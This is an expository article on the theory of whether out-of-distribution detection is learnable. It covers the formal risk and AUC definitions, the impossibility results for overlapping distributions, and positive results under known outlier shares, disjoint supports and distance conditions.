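# Learnability of out-of-distribution detection

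## The detection problem and what learnable means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives inputs from outside the distribution that produced its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and surveys the task together with four closely related ones: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection. The theory of learnability concerns whether any algorithm, given enough ordinary data, can guarantee few mistakes on inputs of a kind absent from that data, which is a narrower question than how to design good detectors.

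An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, can output only the ten classes in that collection, which include cats, ships and trucks. If someone gives it a handwritten digit from another collection, MNIST, it will still output one of the ten. A detector adds an eleventh output for everything outside those classes. Digits should be easy to flag because they look nothing like photographs. Images from CIFAR-100, a collection in the same style but with other classes, are harder. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) pairs CIFAR-10 with MNIST as an example of "far" OOD detection and with CIFAR-100 as an example of "near" OOD detection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) mentions two practical cases, a self-driving car in novel driving conditions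 and a medical-image classifier in a hospital with different protocols.

### The formal model

The model comes from an earlier conference paper by largely the same group, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Number the known classes 1 to K. An in-distribution (ID) distribution P generates inputs together with their class labels. An outlier distribution Q generates inputs that belong to none of the K classes. The learning algorithm receives n labelled examples, each an independent draw from P, and nothing from Q. At test time inputs arrive without labels from the mixture

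(1 − π)·P + π·Q,

where π, the outlier share, is the fraction of test inputs that come from Q. The detector should put every input from P into its correct class and every input from Q into one extra class, K + 1. It does not have to tell one sort of outlier from another, so a single extra class will do.

A loss function puts a price on each mistake; the simplest charges 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The risk of a detector h is its expected loss on the test mixture, and it splits into two parts:

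R(h) = (1 − π)·Rᵢₙ(h) + π·Rₒᵤₜ(h).

With the simple loss, Rᵢₙ is the error rate on ID inputs, which covers both false alarms and confusions between known classes, and Rₒᵤₜ is the fraction of outliers that the detector fails to flag. Suppose a detector errs on 5% of ID inputs and misses 40% of outliers. Its risk is 0.045 + 0.04 = 0.085 at π = 0.1 and 0.225 at π = 0.5. A detector can also have low risk without detecting any outliers. If it classifies ID inputs perfectly and never flags anything, its risk is only 0.01 when outliers make up 1% of the test data.

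Many detectors in use produce a score first, for instance the highest class probability that the classifier assigns to the input, and flag the input if the score falls below a threshold. The usual measure for a score r is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random ID input x scores higher than a random outlier x′, with ties counting one half:

AUC(r) = Pr[r(x) > r(x′)] + ½·Pr[r(x) = r(x′)].

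Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.6. Of the six pairs, the ID input scores higher in four, the same in one and lower in one, so the AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A constant score has an AUC of 0.5. The share of outliers does not affect the AUC, because x is drawn from P and x′ from Q separately. The AUC also does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but leaves open where to set the threshold.

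### PAC learning and the VC dimension

"Learnable" has an exact meaning in ordinary supervised learning, and the definitions for OOD detection adapt it. It comes from the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984; *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys later work on the framework. In the basic form, an unknown yes/no rule from a known hypothesis class H labels inputs drawn from an unknown distribution. An algorithm PAC learns H if, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, it needs only a finite number of examples N(ε, δ) to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. N cannot depend on the distribution or the true rule. H is PAC learnable if such an algorithm exists. In the "agnostic" variant, H need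 not contain a perfect rule, and the algorithm only has to output a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in H.

Whether a class is learnable in this sense depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible yes/no labelling of them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of rules that answer "yes" inside some interval of the number line and "no" outside it has VC dimension 2. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points, no interval can include the outer two and leave out the middle one.

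A class of yes/no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the same holds in the agnostic case. For any one rule fixed in advance, the error rate on a large sample is very likely to be close to the true error rate. But when an algorithm chooses among infinitely many rules, one of them may fit the sample by luck. On any given sample, though, most of these rules give the same labels as other rules. Intervals, for example, can label 100 points in only 5,051 ways, out of roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings. When the VC dimension is finite, the number of distinct labellings grows only polynomially with the sample size, while the chance that a given rule's sample error is far from its true error shrinks exponentially. A large enough sample therefore gives nearly correct error rates for all the rules at once, a property called uniform convergence, so the algorithm can pick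 the rule that does best on the sample.

The converse argument in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) starts from a class that shatters arbitrarily large sets. The true labels on such a set can be arbitrary bits, so the labels of the sampled points carry no information about the other labels.

### Learning without the second class

The argument fails for OOD detection because the sample comes only from P, which allows an estimate of Rᵢₙ but not of Rₒᵤₜ. Garov and Chaudhuri describe the task as broadly equivalent to PAC learning with all the examples of one of the two labels removed.

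Let P, the distribution of ID inputs, be uniform between 0 and 1, and let a detector accept whatever lies inside its interval. The interval from 0 to 1, the interval from −5 to 5 and the whole line all make no errors on the training data. In supervised learning, examples labelled "no" would rule out the intervals that are too wide, but here the training data contains no such examples. A finite VC dimension still ensures that the sample gives a good estimate of each interval's false-alarm rate, but the sample gives no information about whether the outliers lie at 1.1 or at 30. Choosing the shortest interval around the data is sensible only if we already assume that ID inputs fill an interval and that outliers fall outside it. Without assumptions like these, a finite VC dimension is not enough, and Garov and Chaudhuri give a hypothesis class of VC dimension 1 for which no algorithm succeeds.

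Two problems with the same ID distribution P but different outlier distributions produce the same training data, so any detector an algorithm learns from those data has to work for both. Any guarantee therefore depends on which outlier distributions can be paired with a given P. The theory calls a pair (P, Q) of an ID distribution and an outlier distribution a domain. (Fang and colleagues also include the share π in the domain.) It specifies the allowed pairs with a domain space, the set of domains on which the algorithm has to succeed. The algorithm's design may depend on the domain space but not on the particular domain.

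The largest domain space contains every pair of distributions. A smaller one, the separate space, contains only the pairs in which P and Q have disjoint supports, meaning roughly that no region of inputs belongs to both. Other spaces are restricted to finitely many ID distributions. Fang and colleagues justify this restriction by noting that developers build their detectors from a finite list of datasets such as CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet. In each case the guarantee covers even the worst domain in the space. Benchmarks are not deliberately chosen to be the worst case, so good benchmark results are compatible with a negative theorem about a large domain space.

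With these terms in place, Fang and colleagues define learnability under risk. OOD detection is learnable in a domain space for a hypothesis class H if there are an algorithm A and a sequence e(n), falling to zero as n grows, such that for every domain in the space

E[ R(A(S)) − inf R(h) ] ≤ e(n).

Here S is a sample of n draws from P, the expectation is over such samples, and the infimum is over all h in H. If π = 0 in every domain, this is agnostic PAC learnability. The definition uses the average excess risk where the PAC definition uses ε and δ, but the two are equivalent for a bounded loss. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the excess risk reaches ε is at most e(n)/ε, which tends to zero. Conversely, if the excess risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and at most some bound M otherwise, its average is at most ε + Mδ.

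A learnable problem can still yield a poor detector, because the algorithm's output is compared only with the best detector in H. A class with a single worthless detector is therefore trivially learnable. The definition is useful in practice when, for every domain in the space, H contains detectors whose risk is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. Such problems are called realizable. Fang and colleagues also define learnability for scores, requiring that the expected gap between the best AUC attainable in the class and the AUC of the algorithm's output shrink to zero at one rate for all domains.

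### One detector for every outlier share

Training data from P contain no trace of π. The share of outliers might be one in a million or one in two, and it can change after deployment. Fang and colleagues therefore introduce a stricter notion, strong learnability. The output of the algorithm must come within e(n) of the minimum of

(1 − α)·Rᵢₙ(h) + α·Rₒᵤₜ(h)

for every weight α from 0 to 1, whatever the real π. At α = 0 only ID inputs count, and at α = 1 only outliers do. A strongly learnable problem is thus one where a single detector gets close to the lowest possible ID error and to the lowest possible rate of missed outliers at once. The detector that never flags anything no longer passes merely because outliers are rare. Part of the motive was to bring the definition nearer to practice, where researchers already judge detectors by the AUC and related measures so as not to depend on an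 unknown share.

Strong learnability needs no separate theory. A domain space is prior-unknown if, whenever it contains a domain with one outlier share, it also contains the domains with the same P and Q and every other share below 1. Learnability and strong learnability coincide in such a space. The training data are the same for all these domains, so the algorithm's output cannot depend on the share, and one output must satisfy the inequality for all of them. Letting the share tend to 1 then gives the bound for outliers alone. Any domain space can be made prior-unknown by adding the missing shares, and strong learnability in the original space is equivalent to learnability in the enlarged one. Fang and colleagues therefore state their theorems for prior-unknown spaces.

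This requirement is hard to meet when P and Q overlap. If an input x has density p(x) under P and q(x) under Q, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best decision is to flag x when π·q(x) exceeds (1 − π)·p(x). When the densities are equal, that means flagging x if π is above one half and accepting it if π is below. No single detector is therefore best for every π, and the first impossibility theorem of Fang and colleagues relies on this conflict. One may object that operators often know more about π than the definition assumes. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a batch of unlabeled test inputs could be used to estimate π, though that already goes beyond training on ID data alone.

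### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Fang and colleagues' definition uses a single sequence e(n) for the whole domain space. Garov and Chaudhuri treat this uniformity separately from the rest of the definition. They drop the class labels and consider detectors that output only "ID" or "outlier". OOD detection is uniformly learnable if a bound N(ε, δ) exists such that, for every domain in the space, the algorithm draws at most N(ε, δ) ID examples and outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a detector whose risk is within ε of the best in the class. It is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm achieves the same accuracy and confidence on every domain and stops with probability 1, but with no common bound on the number of examples. That number may range from hundreds on easy domains to millions on hard ones. Non-uniform learnability is still stronger than success in the limit, because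 the algorithm must decide from the data when it has seen enough examples.

A simple example separates uniform from non-uniform learnability. Let P be uniform over k distinct inputs, with k finite but unknown, and let outliers be anything else. A detector that accepts exactly the inputs it has already seen never misses an outlier. Its false-alarm rate is the share of the k inputs not yet seen, which averages about e^(−n/k) after n draws. Bringing that average down to 5% takes about 3,000 draws if k is 1,000, and about 3 million if k is a million. No single sample size is enough for every k, whatever the algorithm, because when k is far larger than the sample, nearly all ID inputs are still unseen and nothing distinguishes them from outliers. The problem is therefore not uniformly learnable. It is non-uniformly learnable, because the algorithm can periodically draw a fresh batch and stop once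 it has seen every input in the batch before. If the batches grow suitably, the chance of ever stopping too early stays below δ, and the procedure eventually stops because k is finite.

Garov and Chaudhuri also relax the treatment of the outlier share π, which is fixed and known in advance in both of their definitions. For realizable problems, this does not change what is learnable. If the lowest possible risk is zero, the algorithm can aim for a risk of at most ε·min(π, 1 − π). Since the risk is a weighted sum of Rᵢₙ and Rₒᵤₜ, both are then at most ε, and the detector does well for every share. This target is stricter than ε. With π = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, for example, the algorithm has to reach a risk of 0.005. For problems that are not realizable, knowing π can make detection learnable even in some domains where P and Q overlap, because the algorithm can use the known share to settle each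 conflict.

Realizability also makes the choice of hypothesis class much less important. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a realizable problem is learnable for some class, it remains learnable when the algorithm may choose from all possible detectors. They therefore use the class of all detectors throughout, and whether learning succeeds then depends only on the domain space. The hypothesis class matters much more in the results of Fang and colleagues, so a negative theorem in one paper and a positive one in the other need not contradict each other.

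### One known class or many

When K = 1, the class labels carry no information, and the detector only has to separate ID inputs from outliers. This special case is one-class novelty detection, which has its own statistical literature. Studying only this case loses little generality when the supports of P and Q are disjoint. Garov and Chaudhuri show that one can then learn an ID-or-outlier detector and an ordinary classifier separately, each with half of the permitted error and half of the permitted failure probability, and apply the classifier to the inputs the detector accepts.

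When the supports overlap, the two-stage construction can fail to minimize the total risk. In the paper's example, two known classes are equally likely, both classes and the outliers are uniform on the same interval, and an input is an outlier with probability π = 0.4. At every point an input is more likely to be ID than an outlier, so the best detector accepts everything. The classifier can then only guess between the two classes, and the total risk is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Flagging everything has a risk of 0.6, which is lower because "outlier" (0.4) is more probable than either class (0.3 each).

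## Why no detector works against every outlier distribution

Suppose a detector flags inputs from the ID distribution P with probability a < 1. It then accepts inputs from P with probability 1 − a. Let the outlier distribution Q be P conditioned on the input being accepted. The detector flags none of these outliers, so its detection power against Q is zero. If the detector is instead randomized, it flags each input x with some probability f(x). The average of f(x) under P is a, so f(x) is at most a on some set of inputs with positive probability under P. If all the outliers come from that set, the detector's power is at most a. Flagging every input with the same probability a does at least as well.

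This argument applies equally to a detector built from ten examples and to one built with exact knowledge of P, because it does not depend on how the detector was trained. But the outliers are chosen after the detector is fixed, and a different detector might catch all of them.

### Scores at chance level

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a related result for scores that holds at every threshold at once. The score can be any function of a single input, even one designed with exact knowledge of P. The only assumption is that, with positive probability, an input shares its score with other inputs. This is usually true of images, since a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and its score is a single number.

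Under this premise, some outlier distribution Q differs from P but produces exactly the same distribution of scores. We can construct Q by moving probability between inputs that share a score. For each score that several inputs share, we choose a subset of those inputs that has some but not all of their probability. We reduce the subset's probability by a constant factor and raise that of the other inputs with the same score to compensate. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. Every threshold therefore flags outliers from Q exactly as often as ID inputs, so the power equals the false-alarm rate and the AUC is 0.5.

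In an example from the paper, P is a standard normal distribution in the plane, and the score is the logarithm of its density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Each outlier is a point drawn from P, with the sign of its second coordinate flipped if the point lies in the second or fourth quadrant. All outliers therefore lie in the first and third quadrants, but their distances from the origin have the same distribution as those of ID inputs, so no score computed from the density alone can separate the two. A score that is low in the first and third quadrants and high in the other two does better, with an AUC of 0.75, but its AUC falls to 0.25 against outliers confined to the second and fourth quadrants.

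This construction does not apply to scores that give every input a different value, but such scores can still fail on some outlier distributions. For example, if P is uniform on [0, 1] and the score is x itself, outliers drawn uniformly from [0.5, 1] reduce the AUC to 0.25.

Part of the difficulty is that a detector must judge each input separately. Anyone given a hundred outliers from the example in the plane would notice that none lay in the second or fourth quadrant, but a single point can't show this pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores makes sense only once researchers have specified the outlier distributions of interest. The ratio of the ID density to the density of one outlier distribution is the best possible score against that distribution, but it has less power against others.

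Experiments with real detectors show similar trade-offs. Pimentel, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection*, studied unlabeled data that contain anomalies. They removed 90% of the zeros from the MNIST digits and treated the remaining 600 or so as anomalies, giving each a random wrong label. A network that predicted labels found fewer than 500 of them among the 800 images it ranked most suspicious. An autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs poorly, found only 30. When the anomalies were instead digits that a weak classifier had misread, the autoencoder did well and the label predictor lost its advantage. The paper concludes that performance guarantees require prior assumptions about the anomalies.

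*GradPCA* (2025) compares detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data relative to the data's spread. With one ImageNet classifier, this detector had an AUC of 0.92 when the outliers were pictures of textures and 0.23 when they were nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection. With another classifier, which had more pretraining, the AUC was about 0.92 on both, so performance also depended on the classifier.

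### The linear condition

So far, the outliers have depended on the detector. The impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues start instead from a conflict between outlier shares. The best detector for one share of outliers may not be the best for another, even when P and Q are both fixed and known.

Write mᵢₙ for the lowest ID error that any detector in the hypothesis class H can reach, mₒᵤₜ for the lowest outlier error, and m(π) for the lowest risk at share π. (Strictly, each is an infimum, which detectors in H may only approach.) The linear condition under risk is that

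m(π) = (1 − π)·mᵢₙ + π·mₒᵤₜ

for every π from 0 up to but not including 1. The left side can never be smaller than the right, because every detector has an ID error of at least mᵢₙ and an outlier error of at least mₒᵤₜ. It can be larger, because the detector with the lowest ID error need not be the one with the lowest outlier error.

Learnability requires this condition whenever the domain space is prior-unknown, that is, whenever it contains P and Q with every share below 1. The proof is short. Let an algorithm learn with excess risk at most e(n), and let u and v be the expected ID error and outlier error of the detector it outputs after n draws from P. Since the draws contain no information about π, u and v are the same for every share. Learnability therefore gives

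(1 − π)·u + π·v ≤ m(π) + e(n) for every π.

1. At π = 0, this becomes u ≤ mᵢₙ + e(n).
2. As π approaches 1, the left side approaches v. On the right, m(π) approaches mₒᵤₜ, because the ID error of any detector then has almost no weight. Hence v ≤ mₒᵤₜ + e(n).
3. The algorithm's own risk cannot be below the minimum, so m(π) ≤ (1 − π)·u + π·v. Inserting the bounds on u and v gives m(π) ≤ (1 − π)·mᵢₙ + π·mₒᵤₜ + e(n).
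4. As n grows, e(n) falls to zero and leaves m(π) ≤ (1 − π)·mᵢₙ + π·mₒᵤₜ. The opposite inequality always holds, so the two sides are equal.

Fang and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient for a space that contains only one pair (P, Q), with every share. If it holds at π = 0.5, then for any chosen margin, some detector has a risk within that margin of (mᵢₙ + mₒᵤₜ)/2. Its ID error and outlier error must then both be close to their minimums, which makes it nearly optimal for every share. An algorithm designed for this pair can ignore the data and output such detectors, with a margin that shrinks as n grows. In larger spaces the condition is only necessary, since an algorithm must also work without knowledge of Q.

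A simple case in which the condition fails has P uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [0.5, 1.5], with no restriction on the detectors. A detector that flags nothing has zero ID error, and one that flags everything has zero outlier error, so the linear condition would require m(π) = 0 for every share. But ID inputs and outliers both occur between 0.5 and 1, where each density is 1. Flagging that whole stretch adds 0.5·(1 − π) to the risk, and accepting it adds 0.5·π. Outside it a detector need not make any mistakes. The lowest possible risk is therefore

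m(π) = 0.5·min(π, 1 − π),

which is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and 0.05 at π = 0.1 or 0.9.

A detector that accepts the shared stretch is optimal at π = 0.1, with a risk of 0.05, but at π = 0.9 its risk is 0.45, nine times the minimum. Flagging half of the stretch gives a risk of 0.25 at every share, which is 0.2 above the minimum at both π = 0.1 and π = 0.9. Any detector's ID error and outlier error add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, even though either can be zero on its own. More training data therefore cannot bring e(n) below 0.25.

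### Overlapping distributions

The same argument works for any P and Q that overlap, meaning that their densities p and q are both positive on a region that is not negligible. At each input x, a detector either flags, which contributes p(x) to its ID error, or accepts, which contributes q(x) to its outlier error. Hence, with the simple loss,

Rᵢₙ(h) + Rₒᵤₜ(h) ≥ M, where M = ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx,

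and M is positive exactly when P and Q overlap. If H contains detectors with ID errors arbitrarily close to zero, and others with outlier errors arbitrarily close to zero, then e(n) must be at least M/2. This is the reasoning behind a lemma of Fang and colleagues: in a prior-unknown space, a single overlapping domain for which both minimum errors are zero makes detection unlearnable.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no test can separate overlapping distributions without error. This unavoidable error alone does not make a problem unlearnable, because even the best detector in H makes errors. The lemma also depends on the conflict between shares.

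Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable in the total space, which contains every pair of distributions, as soon as H contains two detectors that disagree about whether some input x is an outlier. Suppose P and Q both put all their probability on x, and P gives x the same class label as the detector that accepts it. That detector has zero ID error and the other has zero outlier error, yet the lowest risk at share π is min(π, 1 − π). The theorem leaves out only classes in which all detectors flag the same inputs, and these have nothing to learn about outliers. But the proof relies on a case in which the outliers are identical to ID inputs, where nobody would expect detection to work, so we learn little from it about more reasonable spaces.

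A theorem about neural networks applies to any prior-unknown space. It assumes one known class (K = 1) and two kinds of hypothesis class. In one, a fully connected network of fixed size chooses between "ID" and "outlier" directly. In the other, the detector computes a score from the network's outputs and compares it with a threshold. The theorem covers three common scores:

- the largest softmax probability, which is the highest class probability after a standard conversion of the outputs into probabilities;
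- the same probability after dividing the outputs by a constant called the temperature;
- the energy score, T·log Σ exp(fₖ/T), where fₖ are the outputs and T is the temperature.

If even one domain in the space has overlap, detection is unlearnable for all of these hypothesis classes. This is because a network with all its weights at zero gives the same outputs for every input, and suitable constants make the detector accept everything or flag everything. When K = 1, there is only one ID class, so accepting everything gives zero ID error, and flagging everything gives zero outlier error. Both premises of the lemma therefore hold automatically.

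How much the detector loses depends on M, which the yes-or-no result does not reflect. If M is 0.01, the argument above shows only that e(n) cannot fall below 0.005. For this pair, a detector that accepts x when p(x) exceeds q(x) and flags it otherwise has ID and outlier errors that add up to 0.01, so its excess risk is at most 0.01 at every share. Such a detector would satisfy most users, although the problem counts as unlearnable. In practice, an overlap this small would matter far less than the difficulty of finding such a detector without data from Q. Fang and colleagues suggest that overlap may make some near-outlier tasks unlearnable, but the theorem does not show how much any real pair of datasets overlaps.

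### The same conflict under AUC

The AUC does not depend on π, so different shares no longer conflict. When P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0.5, 1.5], as before, a score that equals 2 below 0.5, 1 between 0.5 and 1, and 0 above 1 has the best possible AUC, 0.875, at every share. If this is the only pair in the domain space, an algorithm can always output that score, so detection is learnable under AUC. It is still not learnable under risk, because the best threshold depends on the share.

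Under AUC, the conflict is between different outlier distributions. Let Q and Q′ be two outlier distributions that the domain space pairs with the same P, and let best(Q) be the highest AUC that any score in the class can reach against Q. The linear condition under AUC is

best(w·Q + (1 − w)·Q′) = w·best(Q) + (1 − w)·best(Q′)

for every weight w from 0 up to but not including 1. The proof that learnability requires it resembles the one for risk. The algorithm receives the same training data whether the outliers come from Q or Q′, so its output must come within e(n) of the best AUC against both. For any fixed score, the AUC against a mixture of outlier distributions is the same mixture of the separate AUCs. The algorithm's expected AUC against the mixture is therefore at least the right-hand side minus e(n), and best(w·Q + (1 − w)·Q′) cannot be lower than that. It cannot exceed the right-hand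 side either, since no score does better than best(Q) against Q or better than best(Q′) against Q′.

Two points are enough to violate the condition. Let P put probability one half on each of two inputs, s and t. Let all the outliers be at s under Q and at t under Q′. Against Q, the best score ranks t above s. A random ID input is t half the time and scores higher than the outlier, and is s half the time and ties with it, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. By symmetry, the best AUC against Q′ is also 0.75. The condition would therefore require an AUC of 0.75 against the even mixture of Q and Q′, but that mixture is P, against which every score has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

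In this example, any score's AUCs against Q and Q′ add up to 1. So whatever an algorithm learns from P, its expected AUC against one of them is at most 0.5, which is at least 0.25 below the best. The example also shows why detection is unlearnable under AUC in the total space. The theorem of Fang and colleagues assumes only that the class contains two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, so one can use that pair as s and t.

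The AUC theorem for neural networks is weaker than the one for risk. It needs two outlier distributions, each concentrated on a different single input that has positive probability under the same discrete P. The uniform example shows that one overlapping pair is not enough. The class must also be rich enough to rank any chosen input strictly below all others. A more general lemma also covers continuous distributions. It requires the class to contain the best possible scores against both Q and Q′. In addition, the region where P overlaps with Q and the region where P overlaps with Q′ must each include some ID inputs outside the other.

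### When the outlier share is known

The negative results under risk depend on requiring one detector to work for every π. A variant of the uniform example shows that detection can be learnable despite overlap when π is known in advance, as Garov and Chaudhuri assume. Let P be uniform on [θ, θ + 1] and Q uniform on [θ + 0.5, θ + 1.5], where θ is unknown, and let π be 0.1. The algorithm draws n ID inputs and accepts everything between the smallest and the largest. On average, the probability that an ID input falls outside this range is 2/(n + 1), and at most half of the outliers fall inside it. The expected risk is therefore at most 0.05 + 1.8/(n + 1), while the best possible risk is 0.05. With 100 draws, the expected risk is within 0.02 of the best possible for every θ.

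If π is 0.9 instead, the algorithm should accept only the range from the smallest input to 0.5 below the largest, which contains no outliers. The problem is learnable for either value of π, though no single detector works for both. An operator only needs to know whether outliers are in the minority, because the two densities are equal wherever they overlap. With other densities, the best decision can change at other values of π, so a rough estimate of π may not be enough.

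Knowing the share helps in this example because the position of P also reveals that of Q. Without such a link, detection can remain unlearnable. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and π = 0.4, and divide [0, 1] into ten equal intervals. The outliers all fall in one of them, but the ID inputs do not show which. Flagging only that interval would give a risk of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A detector that flags a fraction f of [0, 1] has a risk of 0.6·f + 0.4·(1 − f) when averaged over the ten possible positions of the outliers. This average is at least 0.4, so the excess risk is at least 0.34 for at least one position, however many ID inputs the algorithm has drawn.

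Fang and colleagues propose another possible exception, for problems with more than one known class. Their theorem on neural networks requires a single known class (K = 1) because the minimum ID error must be zero. If known classes overlap, even the best classifier misclassifies some inputs, so the lemma no longer applies. They conjecture that detection is then learnable in some special cases despite overlap between P and Q, even for network-based and score-based detectors.

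Any such case must involve a restricted hypothesis class or a loss other than the simple one, which counts every mistake as 1. With that loss and all detectors available, the linear condition still fails. At any point, the most likely of the K classes is correct for at least a fraction 1/K of the ID inputs, whereas flagging an ID input is always a mistake. Accepting inputs in the overlap region instead of flagging them therefore strictly lowers the ID error but strictly raises the outlier error.

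Changing the loss function can remove this conflict. Suppose there are two known classes, equally likely at every input in the overlap region. Confusing them gives a loss of 1, while flagging an ID input gives a loss of only 0.5. This could describe a medical classifier for which a wrong diagnosis is worse than a referral to a doctor. Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability allows such losses. In the overlap region, guessing the class of an ID input gives an average loss of 0.5, the same as flagging it. If the classes are clearly distinct everywhere else, a detector that flags the whole overlap region has the lowest possible average loss on ID inputs and misses no outliers. The linear condition then holds, and detection is learnable for this pair of distributions at every share of outliers.

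## Distance, smoothness and convexity conditions

When the supports of P and Q are disjoint, a detector that accepts exactly the support of P makes no errors at any outlier share π. This removes the conflicts behind the earlier impossibility theorems, but the algorithm still has to find that region from a finite sample. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that disjoint supports alone do not make this possible, even non-uniformly. For every algorithm, some domain gives an expected risk of at least π(1 − π). At π = 0.1 this is 0.09, hardly better than the 0.1 from accepting everything.

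The proof starts with P uniform on [0, 1] and an algorithm that almost always stops within, say, 1,000 draws. It then removes from P an interval so short that 1,000 draws would probably have missed it, moves the interval's tiny probability elsewhere, and puts all the outliers on one point inside the gap. The algorithm usually gets the same data as before, so it can catch these outliers only if it usually flags that point. But the gap could be anywhere, so the algorithm must usually flag each point between 0 and 1. It therefore flags most ID inputs when P has no gap.

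Detectors that each flag a single point are enough for this construction. They form the class of VC dimension 1 mentioned earlier, which Garov and Chaudhuri use to refute a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The conjecture implied that realizable OOD detection is learnable whenever the hypothesis class is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense.

### The maximal zero-outlier-risk procedure

Garov and Chaudhuri build most of their positive results on one cautious rule. Given a sample S, consider every domain in the domain space whose ID support contains S. The maximal zero-outlier-risk procedure accepts an input only if it lies outside the outlier support of all these domains:

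B(S) = ⋂ { complement of supp(Q) : (P, Q) in the domain space, S ⊆ supp(P) }.

The true domain is one of the sets being intersected, so however small the sample, the procedure never accepts an outlier, and its only errors are false alarms, in which it rejects an inlier.

If we assume only that the supports are disjoint, the procedure accepts only the training inputs, because P might be confined to them and outliers might be anywhere else. That was enough in the earlier example with k distinct inputs. But if P has a density, new inputs never exactly repeat old ones, so the procedure flags every new input. Stronger assumptions rule out some of the domains consistent with the training data, which enlarges the accepted region.

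The procedure is a uniform learner if a single sample size makes its false-alarm rate small on every domain. If the rate tends to zero on each domain but no single sample size works for all of them, a non-uniform learner is still possible, because the algorithm can test its current detector on fresh ID inputs and keep drawing samples until the false-alarm rate is low enough.

### Learning from positive examples alone

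The same idea is much older than OOD detection. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, point out that OOD detection without class labels can be viewed as learning from positive examples alone. In that problem, the learner sees random points from an unknown set in a known class H, but is tested on points both inside and outside the set. The standard algorithm outputs the closure of the sample, the intersection of all sets in H that contain the sample. If the domain space pairs every ID distribution inside a set from H with every outlier distribution outside that set, the closure is the region that Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts.

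A class H is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the class of all finite intersections of sets in H has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues credit this theorem to Gereb-Graus (1989). An intersection of intervals is again an interval (or empty), so intervals are learnable. Half-planes have finite VC dimension, but their intersections include all convex polygons, which can shatter any number of points on a circle. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Natarajan showed in 1987 that half-planes are not learnable from positive examples.

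To see why, suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. Say the ID inputs are spread evenly over 999 of the points, all the outliers sit on the remaining one, and the learner has drawn 100 examples. Any of the 900 or more unseen points could be the outlier point. If the learner accepts them all, it misses every outlier, and if it flags them all, it rejects about 90% of ID inputs. A larger sample doesn't help in general, because we can always put more points on the circle.

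Knowing that outliers are rare does not change which classes are learnable. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that the characterization of learnable classes still holds when positive examples are guaranteed a minimum share of the test distribution. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) finds that learners given positive examples can learn more classes if they may also ask whether points they choose are positive, though still fewer than from ordinary labelled data.

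Natarajan's own model was stricter. The learner had to output a set from H and could never accept a negative point, which requires the closure to belong to H. He conjectured that the closure must belong to H even when the learner may accept a few negatives. Ben-David and colleagues refute this with the class that consists of {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i ≥ 3. The closure of a sample containing both 1 and 2 is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. But the learner can output {1, 2, i} with i chosen at random from a long list, and it will rarely pick a number where many negatives lie. For learners that may not randomize, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) shows that learnability can depend on axioms beyond the standard ones of set theory. An OOD detector can usually avoid these complications by using the closure directly.

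These theorems allow any distribution inside the unknown set and any distribution outside it. Garov and Chaudhuri's conditions mostly restrict the distributions instead.

### Supports more than τ apart

Suppose that every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from the ID support. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training input without accepting any outliers. This rule is related to k-nearest-neighbour detectors. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that a new ID input is farther than τ from every training input. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, calls this probability the missing mass and shows that it almost surely tends to zero as the sample grows in a large family of spaces, including Euclidean space of any dimension. Detection is therefore non-uniformly learnable in these spaces.

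OOD detection is not uniformly learnable if the ID support can be arbitrarily large, even when every outlier is at least 2τ from every ID point. Suppose 3N points lie on a line, each 2τ from the next. Let the ID distribution P be uniform on an unknown 2N of them and the OOD distribution Q uniform on the other N. After N draws from P, at least half of the ID probability is on points that the algorithm has not seen, and it cannot distinguish these points from the outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri show that, for every N, the expected risk is at least min(π, (1 − π)/2) for some choice of the 2N points.

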